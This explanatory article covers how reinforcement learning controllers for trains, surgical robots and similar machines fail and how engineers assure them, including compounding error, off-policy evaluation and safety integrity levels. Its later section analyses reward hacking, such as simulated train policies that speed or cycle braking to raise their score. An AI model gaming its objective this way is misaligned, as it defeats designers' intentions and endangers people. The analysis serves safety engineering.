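# Reinforcement learning controllers in high-speed trains, surgical robots and other safety-critical systems: failure modes, assurance and certification

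## What a learned controller is and where it sits in a safety-critical system

A learned controller is software that operates a machine by a rule it acquired in training, rather than one written by engineers as in a conventional controller. The most common way to train one by trial and error is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a computer tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts the rule to raise that score. Researchers have applied RL and its close relative, imitation learning, to trains, surgical robots, chemical plants and aircraft, where a wrong action can injure people. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls a system "safety-critical" if its failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment.

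They are also cyber-physical systems, machines in which software senses and moves physical things in a continuous loop. One of the two definitions of *cyber physical systems* in the US government's NIST glossary adds that the computational and physical parts together determine how such a system behaves. The same driving software can therefore be harmless on a light train with good brakes but dangerous on a heavy one.

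### One control cycle

A metro train under automatic control repeats four steps throughout its run. Onboard sensors take readings, and software uses them to estimate the train's state, which is its position, speed and time under way. The controller then chooses an action, here a level of traction or braking, and the motors or brakes carry it out after a short delay. *Smart Train Operation Algorithms based on Expert Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2020) models the last step as a balance of forces. The train's acceleration depends on the motor or brake force, less the effects of the gradient, a running resistance that rises with speed, the resistance of curves, and the forces between the cars.

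The next cycle starts from wherever the last one left the train, so each action changes the next observation. Engineers call this a closed loop. The number of decisions in one run of the task is called its horizon.

### The Markov decision process

To train a controller by RL, an engineer first has to state the task as a Markov decision process. *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) gives the standard form, a list of five things $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. Train driving makes a convenient example. Zhao (2023), in *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, trains a controller for a simulated metro train of about 338 tonnes on Line 17 in Chengdu, and the task fits the five elements like this:

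| Element | General meaning | In Zhao's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| States $S$ | The situations the controller can be in | Location, speed and running time |
| Actions $A$ | What the controller can do | A number from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full traction) |
| Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | The chance of each next state, given the present state and action | A train model computes the next state from motor force, resistance and gradient |
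| Reward $R(s, a)$ | The score for one step | Minus energy used, minus deviation from the timetable, minus a penalty for jerky driving |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | How much later rewards count | 0.99 |

The rule that training produces is the policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, a function from the observed state to an action (or to probabilities over actions). RL looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

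$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Energy saved at the start of a run can thus still lose out to a late arrival at the end of it. RL algorithms commonly handle this by estimating $Q^*(s,a)$, the best total that the controller can still collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards:

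$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The best action in each state is the one with the highest $Q^*$. Modern systems approximate $Q^*$, the policy or both with neural networks, because a train has too many combinations of location, speed and time to list in a table.

Two features of this set-up matter for safety. First, the Markov assumption means that the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant. Zhao's state does not include how slippery the rails are. On a real line, the same location, speed and brake command would lead to a longer stopping distance on wet leaves than in dry weather, and a policy with only those three inputs would have no direct way to tell the two situations apart. Second, $J$ contains only what the designer put into the reward. Zhao's reward has no term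 for breaking the speed limit, because a separate component blocks commands that would do so.

### How RL differs from classical control and imitation

Railways automated train driving long before anyone tried RL on it. The function that drives the train is called automatic train operation (ATO). In a conventional ATO system, as Zhou and colleagues describe, software first computes a target speed curve for the trip and then controls the train to follow it. A typical tool for the second step is a PID controller, which corrects the speed in proportion to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers tune three numbers, one for each term. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the train at every cycle to predict the next stretch of the run, computes the best sequence of commands for that stretch, and applies only the first. *Review on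 Electric Railway System Optimization* (2026) lists MPC, fuzzy control (control by graded if-then rules) and RL as methods for shaping the speed of high-speed trains.

Control engineering and reinforcement learning (RL) are mathematically closer than their vocabularies suggest. Control engineers minimise a cost where RL researchers maximise a reward, and *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) treats both as the same decision process. If the engineer knows the equations of motion, those equations are linear, and the cost is quadratic, the optimal policy is to multiply the state by a matrix that can be computed in advance. If the equations or the costs are unknown, RL can learn a policy from a large number of trials. The result is usually a neural network whose individual decisions are hard to explain.

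Imitation learning trains a policy without a reward, by having it reproduce the recorded actions of an expert. The expert can be a person or a program. For a railway rescheduling task, *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) generated example runs with a search-based planner, discarded the data from trains that never reached their destination, and trained the policy to copy the rest. One attraction of imitation learning is that nobody has to write out the rules. The model in *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (2025) has no hand-written rules about which stretch of track a train may enter, and its policy learns an approximation of them from past traffic. The approximation is tolerable because the policy only predicts delays, but an approximate safety rule would be a serious problem in a controller.

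A policy trained to copy another controller also tends to inherit that controller's limits. *Reinforcement Learning with Distributed MPC for Fuel-Efficient Platoon Control* (2026), which studies convoys of automated vehicles, chooses RL over supervised training for this reason. A supervised policy would approximate the solutions of a given optimisation problem, while a reward lets the designer ask for something beyond them. The vehicles also carry an MPC controller, which runs in the loop while the policy trains. Hybrids like this are common, so readers can infer little from a project's "RL" label about how much of the machine the learned part controls.

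### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A frozen policy's parameters no longer change once it is in service. The alternative is a policy that keeps adjusting its parameters using data from the real machine. Control engineering used both approaches before RL did. Matni and colleagues mention procedures that automatically tune a PID controller and then leave its settings fixed, as well as the adaptive autopilots of the 1950s, which compensated in flight for changes in altitude, speed and configuration.

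Whether a policy is frozen or keeps learning matters for safety mainly because it affects whether test results still apply. Tests of a frozen policy cover the policy that will run in service. If the policy keeps learning, the version in service next month may behave differently from the one that passed. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) note in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that a policy may need extra training on the physical system after the simulator, since the two never match exactly. Engineers can still freeze the parameters after that training. Even then, the rest of the control loop can change as brakes wear and track ages.

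### What engineers hope to gain

RL has been proposed for train driving because precomputed speed curves are inflexible. Zhou and colleagues say that subway operators fall back on manual driving when the trip time changes or when ageing track changes the resistance. They wanted a policy that sets traction and braking continuously, without a precomputed curve, and balances energy use, punctuality and comfort. In simulations with field data from the Yizhuang Line in Beijing, their two algorithms used less energy than expert drivers and existing ATO algorithms, and handled different trip times and resistance conditions.

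Imrie and colleagues see RL as well suited to machines for which an explicit model of the surroundings is unavailable or hard to build, and to decisions with delayed consequences. The National Academies emphasize flexibility, since learning may let machines such as self-driving cars work in surroundings that nobody has fully mapped.

This last argument has less force on a railway, which is much more orderly than a city street. Energy savings are not a decisive argument for RL either. *Optimizing Train Driving to Minimize the Electricity Cost* (2026) cites work on the Madrid–Barcelona high-speed line that optimised manual driving and measured average savings of 18% to 23%. RL may well add to these savings, but there is little evidence yet from high-speed main lines. *Review on Electric Railway System Optimization* credits RL with strong results in urban rail and calls its use on high-speed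 main lines "largely unexplored".

### Four places for a policy

How much harm a bad decision can do depends heavily on where in the machine the policy sits. There are four main arrangements.

**Adviser.** The policy recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. An example would be a display that shows a train driver when to stop applying power and coast. A bad recommendation causes harm only if the driver follows it, but a driver who has come to trust the display may do so without much thought.

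As a **set-point supervisor**, the policy chooses a target, such as a speed curve or a reactor temperature, and a conventional controller tracks it. Zhao mentions an earlier RL method of this type that plans energy-saving speed profiles for high-speed trains while staying within the limits. Other software can check a target against fixed limits before the machine acts on it.

**Direct controller beneath a protective layer.** The policy commands the motors and brakes itself, and a separate component can overrule it. Zhou and colleagues use a simple rule for this. Suppose a lower speed limit $v_{next}$ begins at a distance $d$ ahead, and the train can brake at $b$ metres per second squared. Leaving aside a correction factor for delay and friction, the highest safe speed now is

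$$v_{safe} = \sqrt{v_{next}^2 + 2bd}$$

If a 15 m/s limit starts 200 metres ahead and the train brakes at 1 m/s², the highest speed from which it can slow down in time is 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. At or above that speed, the train has to brake at once, whatever action the policy outputs. An engineer can check this one-line rule by hand, which nobody can do with the policy's neural network.

**Direct controller without a protective layer.** The policy's command goes straight to the machine. Some research on train driving comes close to this arrangement: among eleven earlier studies that Zhao tabulates, several deal with speeding only by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Zhao objects that the effect of a penalty depends on its weight, and that the designer finds out whether the weight was right only after several simulations. A penalty also works only during training. Once the policy is frozen,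 the penalty can no longer stop a command. (A real train would normally still run under automatic train protection, ATP, a separate function that enforces speed and movement limits by braking.)

The policy's place in the system also determines how much engineers have to prove about the policy itself. Imrie and colleagues point out that the more control an RL component has, the more its safety requirements overlap with those of the whole system. In their example, the policy fully controls a small wheeled vehicle, so the two sets of requirements are identical.

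### Hazard, safe state and safety integrity level

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a train approaching a curve too fast. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies stress that no system has zero risk, and engineers call a system safe when its risk is below a level society tolerates.

A safe state is a condition the system can be put into and left in without harm. For a train this is normally a standstill, so a protective function can respond to most doubts by applying the brakes. An aircraft in flight has no safe state that is as easy to reach, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through a cut may leave the patient worse off than if it had continued.

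The safety integrity level (SIL) grades how dependable a safety function must be, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. For functions that operate continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, ten times lower than the range for the level before. SIL 1 covers rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ per hour, and SIL 4 covers rates from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ per hour. At SIL 4, a single unit running without a break would fail dangerously about once in 11,000 to 114,000 years.

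Short explains in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that the railway standards apply these calculated rates to random failures, such as a component wearing out. The standards treat design errors, including software errors, as unquantifiable and address them by prescribing how engineers must develop the system. A mistake in a learned policy looks much more like a design error, because a frozen policy tends to repeat it whenever the same situation comes up. Engineers can estimate a rate from operating experience, but this takes a long time. Short added up roughly 700 million operating hours of SIL 4 railway equipment, found no reported accident from an unsafe failure, and could conclude only that the accident rate was probably no higher than about 1.4 in a billion per hour. The rate of unsafe failures must be higher than the accident rate, because many of them never lead to an accident.

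Whether a policy needs a SIL depends on where it sits in the system. In *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*, Fowler and Graebner (2023) apply the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems to a hypothetical metro. They class ATP as a "vital" function because its main purpose is to prevent accidents, while ATO exists mainly to run the railway efficiently. Under their threshold, engineers must treat a part of the control system as safety-related if the railway's safety relies on that part failing dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years of continuous running). A policy that drives the train beneath a sound ATP system may therefore not count as safety-related. Without ATP, the policy itself would have to meet that failure target.

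## Why sequential decisions are harder to assure than perception

In aviation, early roadmaps for assuring neural networks dealt mainly with perception, the software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into statements such as "person on the track". Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, note this focus and add that RL controllers still need their own criteria. The usual evidence for a perception component is an error rate on labelled test images, but an RL policy has no direct equivalent.

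### How engineers assure a perception component

Suppose a railway wants a network that detects people on the track. Engineers first define the input domain: the camera model, the range of weather and light, and the train's speeds. They then collect images from that domain, have people label them, and keep some back for testing. Imrie and colleagues list four properties to check in such data. Relevance means that the images come from the camera model used in service. Accuracy means that the labels are correct; for a skin-cancer classifier, for example, at least three experts should check each image. Balance means that each condition has its proper share of the data, and completeness means that the data cover the whole domain, including both day and night.

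If the test images are independent samples of the images the camera will capture in service, the error rate on them estimates the error rate in service. A network that makes no errors on $n$ test images has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate below about $3/n$, so 30,000 images without an error support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000.

Perception is still hard to assure. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, while safety-critical subsystems can have failure rates below $10^{-9}$. The National Academies consider this gap practically impossible to close by statistical learning alone. They also warn that it is hard to define how well a test set covers the possible images. Each image contains so many numbers that it lies far from every other image, and it is hard to list the situations that a test set leaves out.

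The test images do not depend on the network. If the network mislabels image 17, image 18 stays the same. Engineers can also run next year's network on this year's images and compare the two error rates directly.

### The policy affects its own test data

In a closed loop, the next input depends on the last action. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed what this does to a policy that copies an expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, measured on states that the expert visits. Let $T$ be the horizon, and let each decision cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). If $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under the policy and $C(\pi_E)$ the same for the expert, then

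$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + \varepsilon T^2$$

The square comes from two factors of $T$. The policy has $T$ opportunities to make a first mistake. That mistake can take the machine into a state the expert never visited, where the recordings give no guidance, and the policy may then choose badly at every remaining step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, since there are tasks in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of the horizon. They propose a remedy called DAGGER (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers train a policy on the expert's recordings, let it run, and ask the expert what they would have done in each state it reached. They add these answers to the training data, train again, and repeat. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the error rate on the states that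 the policy itself visits, the bound becomes, apart from a constant,

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + u\,\varepsilon T$$

Here $u$ is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

A controller that makes 10 decisions a second for 10 minutes makes 6,000 decisions per run ($T = 6{,}000$). If it disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 decisions and $u = 1$, the corrected policy's extra cost is at most about 0.6 per run. For plain copying, the limit is 3,600, out of a maximum possible cost of 6,000. An accuracy of 99.99% on the expert's states therefore does not rule out a run that goes wrong for more than half its length.

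The figure of 3,600 is a worst case, and a simple calculation gives a lower estimate. Suppose the first mistake takes the machine away from the expert's states for good, and every step from then on has a cost of 1. The chance of at least one mistake in 6,000 decisions is about 45%, and the expected cost is about 1,490, roughly 2,500 times the corrected policy's 0.6.

The bound of 0.6 also assumes that the policy has an error rate of 0.0001 on the states it reaches itself, and that the expert can recover quickly from an error. A policy that achieves this rate on the expert's states may do much worse on its own states. If recovery takes 50 costly steps, the bound rises to 30. In the worst case, $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the correction is then no better than plain copying.

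DAGGER also requires an unfinished policy to operate the machine while the expert watches. Ross and colleagues tested it on the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., where a crash harms no one. Their algorithm lets the expert choose some of the actions during data collection, which would help on real equipment, but few hospitals would let an unfinished policy make mistakes on patients, even with partial supervision. For surgery, most of this correction would probably have to take place in a simulator or on models of tissue.

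An RL policy that practises in a simulator visits its own states from the beginning, so the $\varepsilon T^2$ argument does not apply to its training. Its test results still depend on where it goes, and on where each run starts. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the test dataset with a test plan, which specifies how to run the policy. In their example, RL trains a policy to drive a simulated vehicle to a goal past an obstacle and several unsafe zones. The verification team ran it from random positions and then from positions 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle:

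| Measure | Requirement | Random starts (500 runs) | Starts near the obstacle (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

With so few runs, the difference in success rate could be chance. But the time in unsafe zones went from well within the limit to above it with the same policy. If another part of the system began to leave the vehicle near obstacles more often, the policy's measured performance would get worse without any change to its parameters.

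### Continuous commands and exponential growth

Ross and Bagnell's analysis counts each action as right or wrong. That works for a choice between two buttons but not for a brake command such as 0.413, which a learned policy will almost never reproduce exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which $n$ recordings reduce the policy's error to $1/n$, while the probability of a mismatch, $\varepsilon$, stays at 1. The bound of $\varepsilon T^2$ is then useless because it exceeds the highest possible cost.

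Their main result is a bound in the other direction: in some tasks the error must grow at least this fast. The machines in these tasks are forgiving, in that the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, with or without the expert in control. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the error that training on $n$ recordings can achieve on the expert's data, the error in operation is at least proportional to

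$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \text{cap}\}$$

The cap depends on how sharply the policy's output may vary with its input. At 10 decisions a second, the factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 10 seconds (100 decisions) and about 17,000 after 20 seconds (200 decisions).

The proof uses two machines that look identical in the expert's recordings. Each machine's state has two coordinates. Near the target, the expert's runs never deviate in the first coordinate, so the recordings don't show how either machine responds to such a deviation. Copying the expert determines how the policy reacts to the second coordinate but leaves one free number, $a$, for its reaction to the first. With the construction's parameter set to 0.5, one step multiplies an error in the first coordinate by $1.5 + a$ on one machine and by $a - 0.875$ on the other. The error dies out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1,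 which requires $a$ to be between −2.5 and −0.5 on one machine and between −0.125 and 1.875 on the other. These ranges don't overlap, so any policy that copies the expert closely must fail on at least one of the machines.

The result assumes that the training algorithm does not know the machine's equations of motion and, after the recordings, can neither question the expert nor try out the machine. It also assumes that the policy is smooth, looks only at the present state, and adds no randomness that varies with the state. If the equations were known, a designer could search only among policies that keep the machine stable, though this might take too long to be practical. Trains are in a fairly good position because engineers understand their equations of motion well. Soft tissue under a surgical tool is more worrying. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, for some machines that can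 be unstable without control, the error grows as $2^T$, up to a cap, whatever form the policy takes.

Both results are about the worst task in a family, so they do not predict how a typical robot will behave. They apply to offline RL, which uses a reward but trains the policy only on recorded data, and not to RL that trains the policy in a simulator.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran standard imitation methods on a simulated version of their difficult task. As training continued, the policies' error on held-out expert data fell, but their error when controlling the machine rose. Random commands did better than every trained policy because the machine's own stability kept the resulting deviations small. An engineer who checked only the held-out error would have concluded that the policies were improving.

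Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two techniques robot builders already use avoid exponential growth in error without repeated correction by an expert. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before it uses a new observation. The proof for action chunking covers machines that are stable without feedback. A conventional position controller underneath the policy often provides this stability, which is an argument for letting a learned policy choose targets rather than motor forces. For machines without such stability, they recommend adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data show how the expert recovers. This is simple in a simulator, but much less attractive when the expert is a surgeon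 operating on a patient.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that large imitation policies for robots now almost always use action chunking, which means choosing a sequence of actions from one observation. Why it works is less settled. In their tests on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that chose one action at a time from an older observation did at least as well as policies that used chunks. They conclude that chunking reduces compounding error but also helps in other ways, partly by acting like an average over several different policies. Chunking also creates a safety risk. At 10 decisions a second, a chunk of 20 actions commits the machine for two seconds to a plan based on one observation, and a person can step into its path in that time.

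### No label for a single action

Engineers can label an image of a person correctly without knowing what the train will do next, but they can't tell whether a command such as "40% braking" is correct until they work out its consequences. Imrie and colleagues explain that the relationship between states, actions and results is usually unknown at the start of an RL project, because the policy is meant to learn it. Engineers therefore have to judge sequences of steps rather than single state-action pairs.

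For example, suppose a storage tank overflows above 100 litres and fills at 5 litres per step. After the controller signals the inlet valve to close, liquid keeps flowing in for four more steps, which adds 20 litres. If the controller sends the signal at 78 litres, the level will stop at 98. If it waits one more step, the level will be 83 and the tank will overflow whatever the controller does, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong and the tank still has room for 17 litres.

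What the controller lost by waiting was its place in the set of recoverable states. This set contains every state from which some choice of later actions avoids harm, whatever disturbances occur within stated limits. Engineers can find it by working backwards. Let $V_0$ be all states in which no harm has yet occurred, and define

$$V_{k+1} = \{\, s \in V_k : \text{some action } a \text{ keeps every possible next state in } V_k \,\}$$

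The set $V_k$ then contains the states from which a controller can avoid harm for at least $k$ more steps. Engineers repeat the calculation until the set stops changing, and the states that remain are the recoverable set $V$. For the tank with its valve open, the highest acceptable level falls from 100 litres to 95, 90, 85 and then 80, where it stays.

Once $V$ is known, an action can be labelled safe if every state it could lead to lies in $V$. But the labels depend on the model of the machine. If liquid flowed in for six steps after the order to close, the limit would be 70 litres instead of 80. Waiting at 68 litres would then be unsafe, even though the level and the command would be the same. Computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 possible values per variable, two variables give 10,000 states to check and six give a trillion.

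The controller's inputs must also distinguish recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. If a relevant measurement is missing, as rail slipperiness is in Zhao's train policy, the same inputs can describe a recoverable state one day and an unrecoverable state the next, so no single label for those inputs can be correct in both cases.

The recoverable set is defined by what the best possible controller could do. A particular policy may not take the one action that would prevent an accident, so a run that has stayed within $V$ so far does not prove that the policy will keep it there. If the policy does leave $V$, nobody can correct the mistake, not even the expert in Ross and colleagues' method, and the cost $u$ then includes the whole accident.

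### Logs from another controller

A railway operator with years of recordings from a conventional ATO system can easily use them to evaluate a new perception network, because the recorded images would have been the same whichever network was installed. Using them to evaluate a new policy before it drives a train is harder, because they show only what happened after the old controller's actions.

Statistics offers a correction, known as importance weighting. Let $b(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the old controller chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the same for the new policy. The probability of a whole run is the product of two kinds of term: the controller's choices, and the machine's responses $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The responses are the same under both controllers, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other. What remains is a weight for each recorded run:

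$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Multiplying the cost of each recorded run by its weight and averaging the results estimates the new policy's expected cost. The estimate is correct on average, provided the old controller sometimes tried every action the new policy might take. The method requires no model of the machine.

It is usually far too noisy for long runs. Each ratio has an average of 1 under the old controller, and so does $w$. The average of the squared ratio, called its second moment, is greater than 1 whenever the two controllers differ. If this value is $m$ at every step and the ratios are independent,

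$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = m^T$$

With $m = 1.1$ and 100 steps, this is about 13,800. The weights then have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 117, so most recorded runs barely affect the result and a few dominate it. As a rule of thumb, about 13,800 recorded runs provide as much information as one run of the new policy. For the 6,000 decisions in the earlier example, the number of recorded runs needed has 249 digits.

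Even fairly similar controllers can produce a value of 1.1. This happens, for example, if the old controller chooses between coasting and braking with equal probability and the new one coasts 66% of the time. The second moment grows at least this fast even without the independence assumption, provided $m$ is at least 1.1 in every state.

Real industrial logs are often less informative than this calculation suggests. Many conventional controllers are deterministic, meaning they always give the same command in the same state. The ratio is then undefined for any other command, and the logs contain no evidence about what would have followed it. Accidents are also rare, and if no recorded run ends in one, the weighted estimate of the accident rate is zero for every new policy. Even a record as long and clean as the one Short compiled for railway equipment would therefore not help distinguish a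 good new policy from a dangerous one.

Engineers can instead fit a model of the machine to the logs and run the new policy on that model. The result varies less, but it is only as good as the model in situations where the new policy departs from the old one, and the logs have little data on those situations. In a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues, two machines produce identical recordings but need opposite corrections, which shows how badly this method can fail. Logs are still a good source of data on things the controller does not influence, such as weather, gradients and passenger numbers, which engineers can feed into a simulator.

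### Harm that appears long after its cause

In the tank example, the controller makes its mistake at 78 litres and the tank overflows five steps later. A hazard analysis that covers only the immediate effects of a wrong output will miss this. Harm can also build up without any single wrong output. Imrie and colleagues applied HAZOP, a structured review of how a system could deviate from its intended operation, to their delivery vehicle. They found that a total of around 20 time steps in unsafe zones over the journey could put the goods at substantial risk. Each step in a zone is tolerable by itself, so the analysis has to treat the whole sequence as the hazard.

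Accident investigation has the same difficulty. For a perception component, engineers log the model's output whenever they detect a failure. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the log for an RL policy has to hold sequences of states, and that engineers may have to look further back in time when they analyse it. They suggest that a team could then identify the immediate state and action that led to a crash and override that action in future. This works if the last action caused the harm. In the tank, overriding the final action at 98 litres would not prevent the overflow, which had been developing for five steps by then. Investigators would need to find the last recoverable state in the log and examine the action taken there. Even that action may be only part of the explanation if the policy had been running close to the limit for some time.

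Such an explanation is harder to check than one for an image error. An engineer can give a perception network the same image again, or a slightly altered one, and see whether the error returns. If an engineer alters action 2,000 in a run of 6,000, the 4,000 recorded observations after it no longer apply. The engineer has to generate new ones with a simulator, and any errors in the simulator can affect the answer.

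### How far the contrast holds

Perception has many of the same problems as control when it runs inside a moving machine, and it looks simpler partly because engineers often test it outside the control loop. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people in single images and the train's camera takes 10 images a second. If the errors were independent, the detector would miss a person for a whole second about once in ten trillion times. But errors caused by fog, a dirty lens or unusual clothing persist from one image to the next, and in the extreme case the chance of missing the person for the whole second is still 5%. The error rate per image is the same in both cases, so engineers can't use it to tell them apart. The images also depend on how the train moves, so a new speed policy can change the detector's error rate even if the detector stays the same.

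Control can also be easier to assure than perception. Zhao's policy has three inputs, and a grid of 1,000 values for each gives a billion combinations, few enough for a computer to run a small network on all of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no computer could run a network on every possible image. Some controllers also have labels to check against. Hobbs and Li mention the network version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which was trained by supervised learning on a look-up table of optimal data points. Engineers can compare such a network with the table entry by entry, although a match does not show that the aircraft will stay clear of others in closed-loop operation.

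A policy's actions affect the situations it encounters, so its test data depend on the policy in a way that a fixed set of images does not. Collecting more images or more logs from another controller will not remove this dependence, which is also why importance weighting fails over long runs. Engineers have to run the policy itself, on the real machine or in a simulator, and repeat the runs when the policy changes. A perception component inside the control loop needs such runs too, so the distinction is more between open-loop and closed-loop testing than between perception and control.

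Missing labels and delayed harm distinguish sequential decisions from perception only by degree. Engineers can compute the recoverable set of a small machine with a good model, and a perception system that misses a signal in an image can also cause a collision much later. Compounding error also varies in degree. It can grow roughly as $T$, as $T^2$ or exponentially, depending on how easily the machine and its controllers recover from a mistake.

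By these criteria, a frozen policy with a few measured inputs may be easier to assure than an image network if the machine it controls can stop safely. The hardest case is a policy that controls a surgical robot directly from camera images. Its inputs are as difficult to cover as those of any perception system, and its own movements determine which images it receives.

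## How the training objective and the simulator lead to unsafe behaviour

An RL policy can behave dangerously even when its training has worked as intended. Sometimes the reward function gives an unsafe action the highest score. In other cases, an action that is safe in the training simulator is unsafe on the real machine.

### When breaking a limit earns the higher score

A designer who wants a train to be punctual, economical, comfortable and safe has to combine these aims in one number. A typical reward for a whole trip is

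$$R = -w_E E - w_T D - w_C J - w_O O$$

Here $E$ is the energy used, $D$ is the delay in seconds, $J$ is a measure of jerky driving, and $O$ is 1 if the train exceeded the speed limit and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ determine how much of one aim the policy gives up for another.

Suppose the reward function deducts 1 point for each second of delay and 50 points for overspeed, and a train is running 60 seconds late. If the train can make up the whole delay by speeding, it avoids a 60-point penalty by taking a 50-point one. Unless the penalties for extra energy use and jerk exceed 10 points, speeding is the optimal policy, and better training only makes the controller more likely to learn it. Raising the overspeed penalty to 100 points would fix this case, but not one in which speeding could make up two minutes.

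The weights in published work can be just as unbalanced. Zhou and colleagues deduct 70 points for each second by which their simulated metro train misses its scheduled arrival time. With their energy weight of 0.13, the more energy-efficient of their two policies loses about 67 points for energy over a whole 101-second trip. A 50-point overspeed penalty would therefore be smaller than the penalty for a one-second delay. Their reward has no overspeed term, because fixed rules correct each action before the train carries it out. *Optimizing Train Driving to Minimize the Electricity Cost* describes an RL strategy that uses parameters from the Wuhan–Guangzhou high-speed line and a reward that balances punctuality and energy. Unless something else enforces the speed limit, this kind of reward gives the policy no incentive to stay within it.

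The shape of a penalty matters as well as its size. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) penalises a car by the square of its relative overspeed. The penalty before weighting is 0.04 at 20% above the limit but only 0.0025 at 5%, so small violations are barely penalised. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead uses a speed reward that rises steadily up to the limit and a fixed penalty above it. The reward is therefore highest exactly at the limit, and a speedometer that reads 2% low would put the car over it.

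Even an enormous penalty for serious harm may not prevent a policy from risking it, because RL maximises an expected total. The same driving framework sets such a penalty for collisions, so that avoiding them dominates every other aim. But if an action causes a collision once in a million attempts and the penalty is a million points, the risk lowers the expected total by one point, the same as one second of delay in the first example. Discounting shrinks the penalty further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 10,000-point penalty that arrives 500 steps after the mistake counts for about 66 points when the policy makes the decision.

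Large penalties can also prevent the policy from learning at all. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) compared different weights for constraint violations in ordinary RL training. The policy earned its highest return at a weight of 0.1, and training did not converge at weights above 1. Designers often find workable weights by repeated testing, as in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026). Repeated testing is a reasonable way to balance common outcomes, but a few hundred test runs provide almost no evidence about a one-in-a-million collision.

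### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The speeding train is a simple case because the designer knew that speed and delay had to be traded off. Other cases are harder to foresee because the reward measures something slightly different from what the designer wanted.

Zhao's reward, for example, has separate weights for the energy a train draws and the energy it recovers when braking. Suppose braking recovers 60% of the energy, and a designer gives recovered energy twice the weight of energy drawn. Each unit drawn then subtracts 1 point from the score, and braking adds back 1.2, so the controller can raise its score by accelerating and braking repeatedly. With equal weights, each unit would lower the score by 0.4 points, removing this incentive.

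Ending a run after a violation can also encourage violations. *CaRL* (2025), which trains policies for simulated road driving, rewards progress along the route and ends the run after a collision or a red-light violation. This deters violations because the policy loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route, plus an extra point. In Zhou and colleagues' reward, every term is a penalty, so if a designer added the same rule, a policy that expected a long delay could improve its score by speeding at once to end the run.

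An imitation policy has no reward to exploit, but if the recorded drivers regularly go slightly over the speed limit, an accurate copy will too.

### What a limit on average cost permits

Constrained RL separates safety from the reward. The designer defines a cost $c$, such as one point for each second of overspeed, and sets a limit $d$ on its expected total. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, write the problem as

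$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

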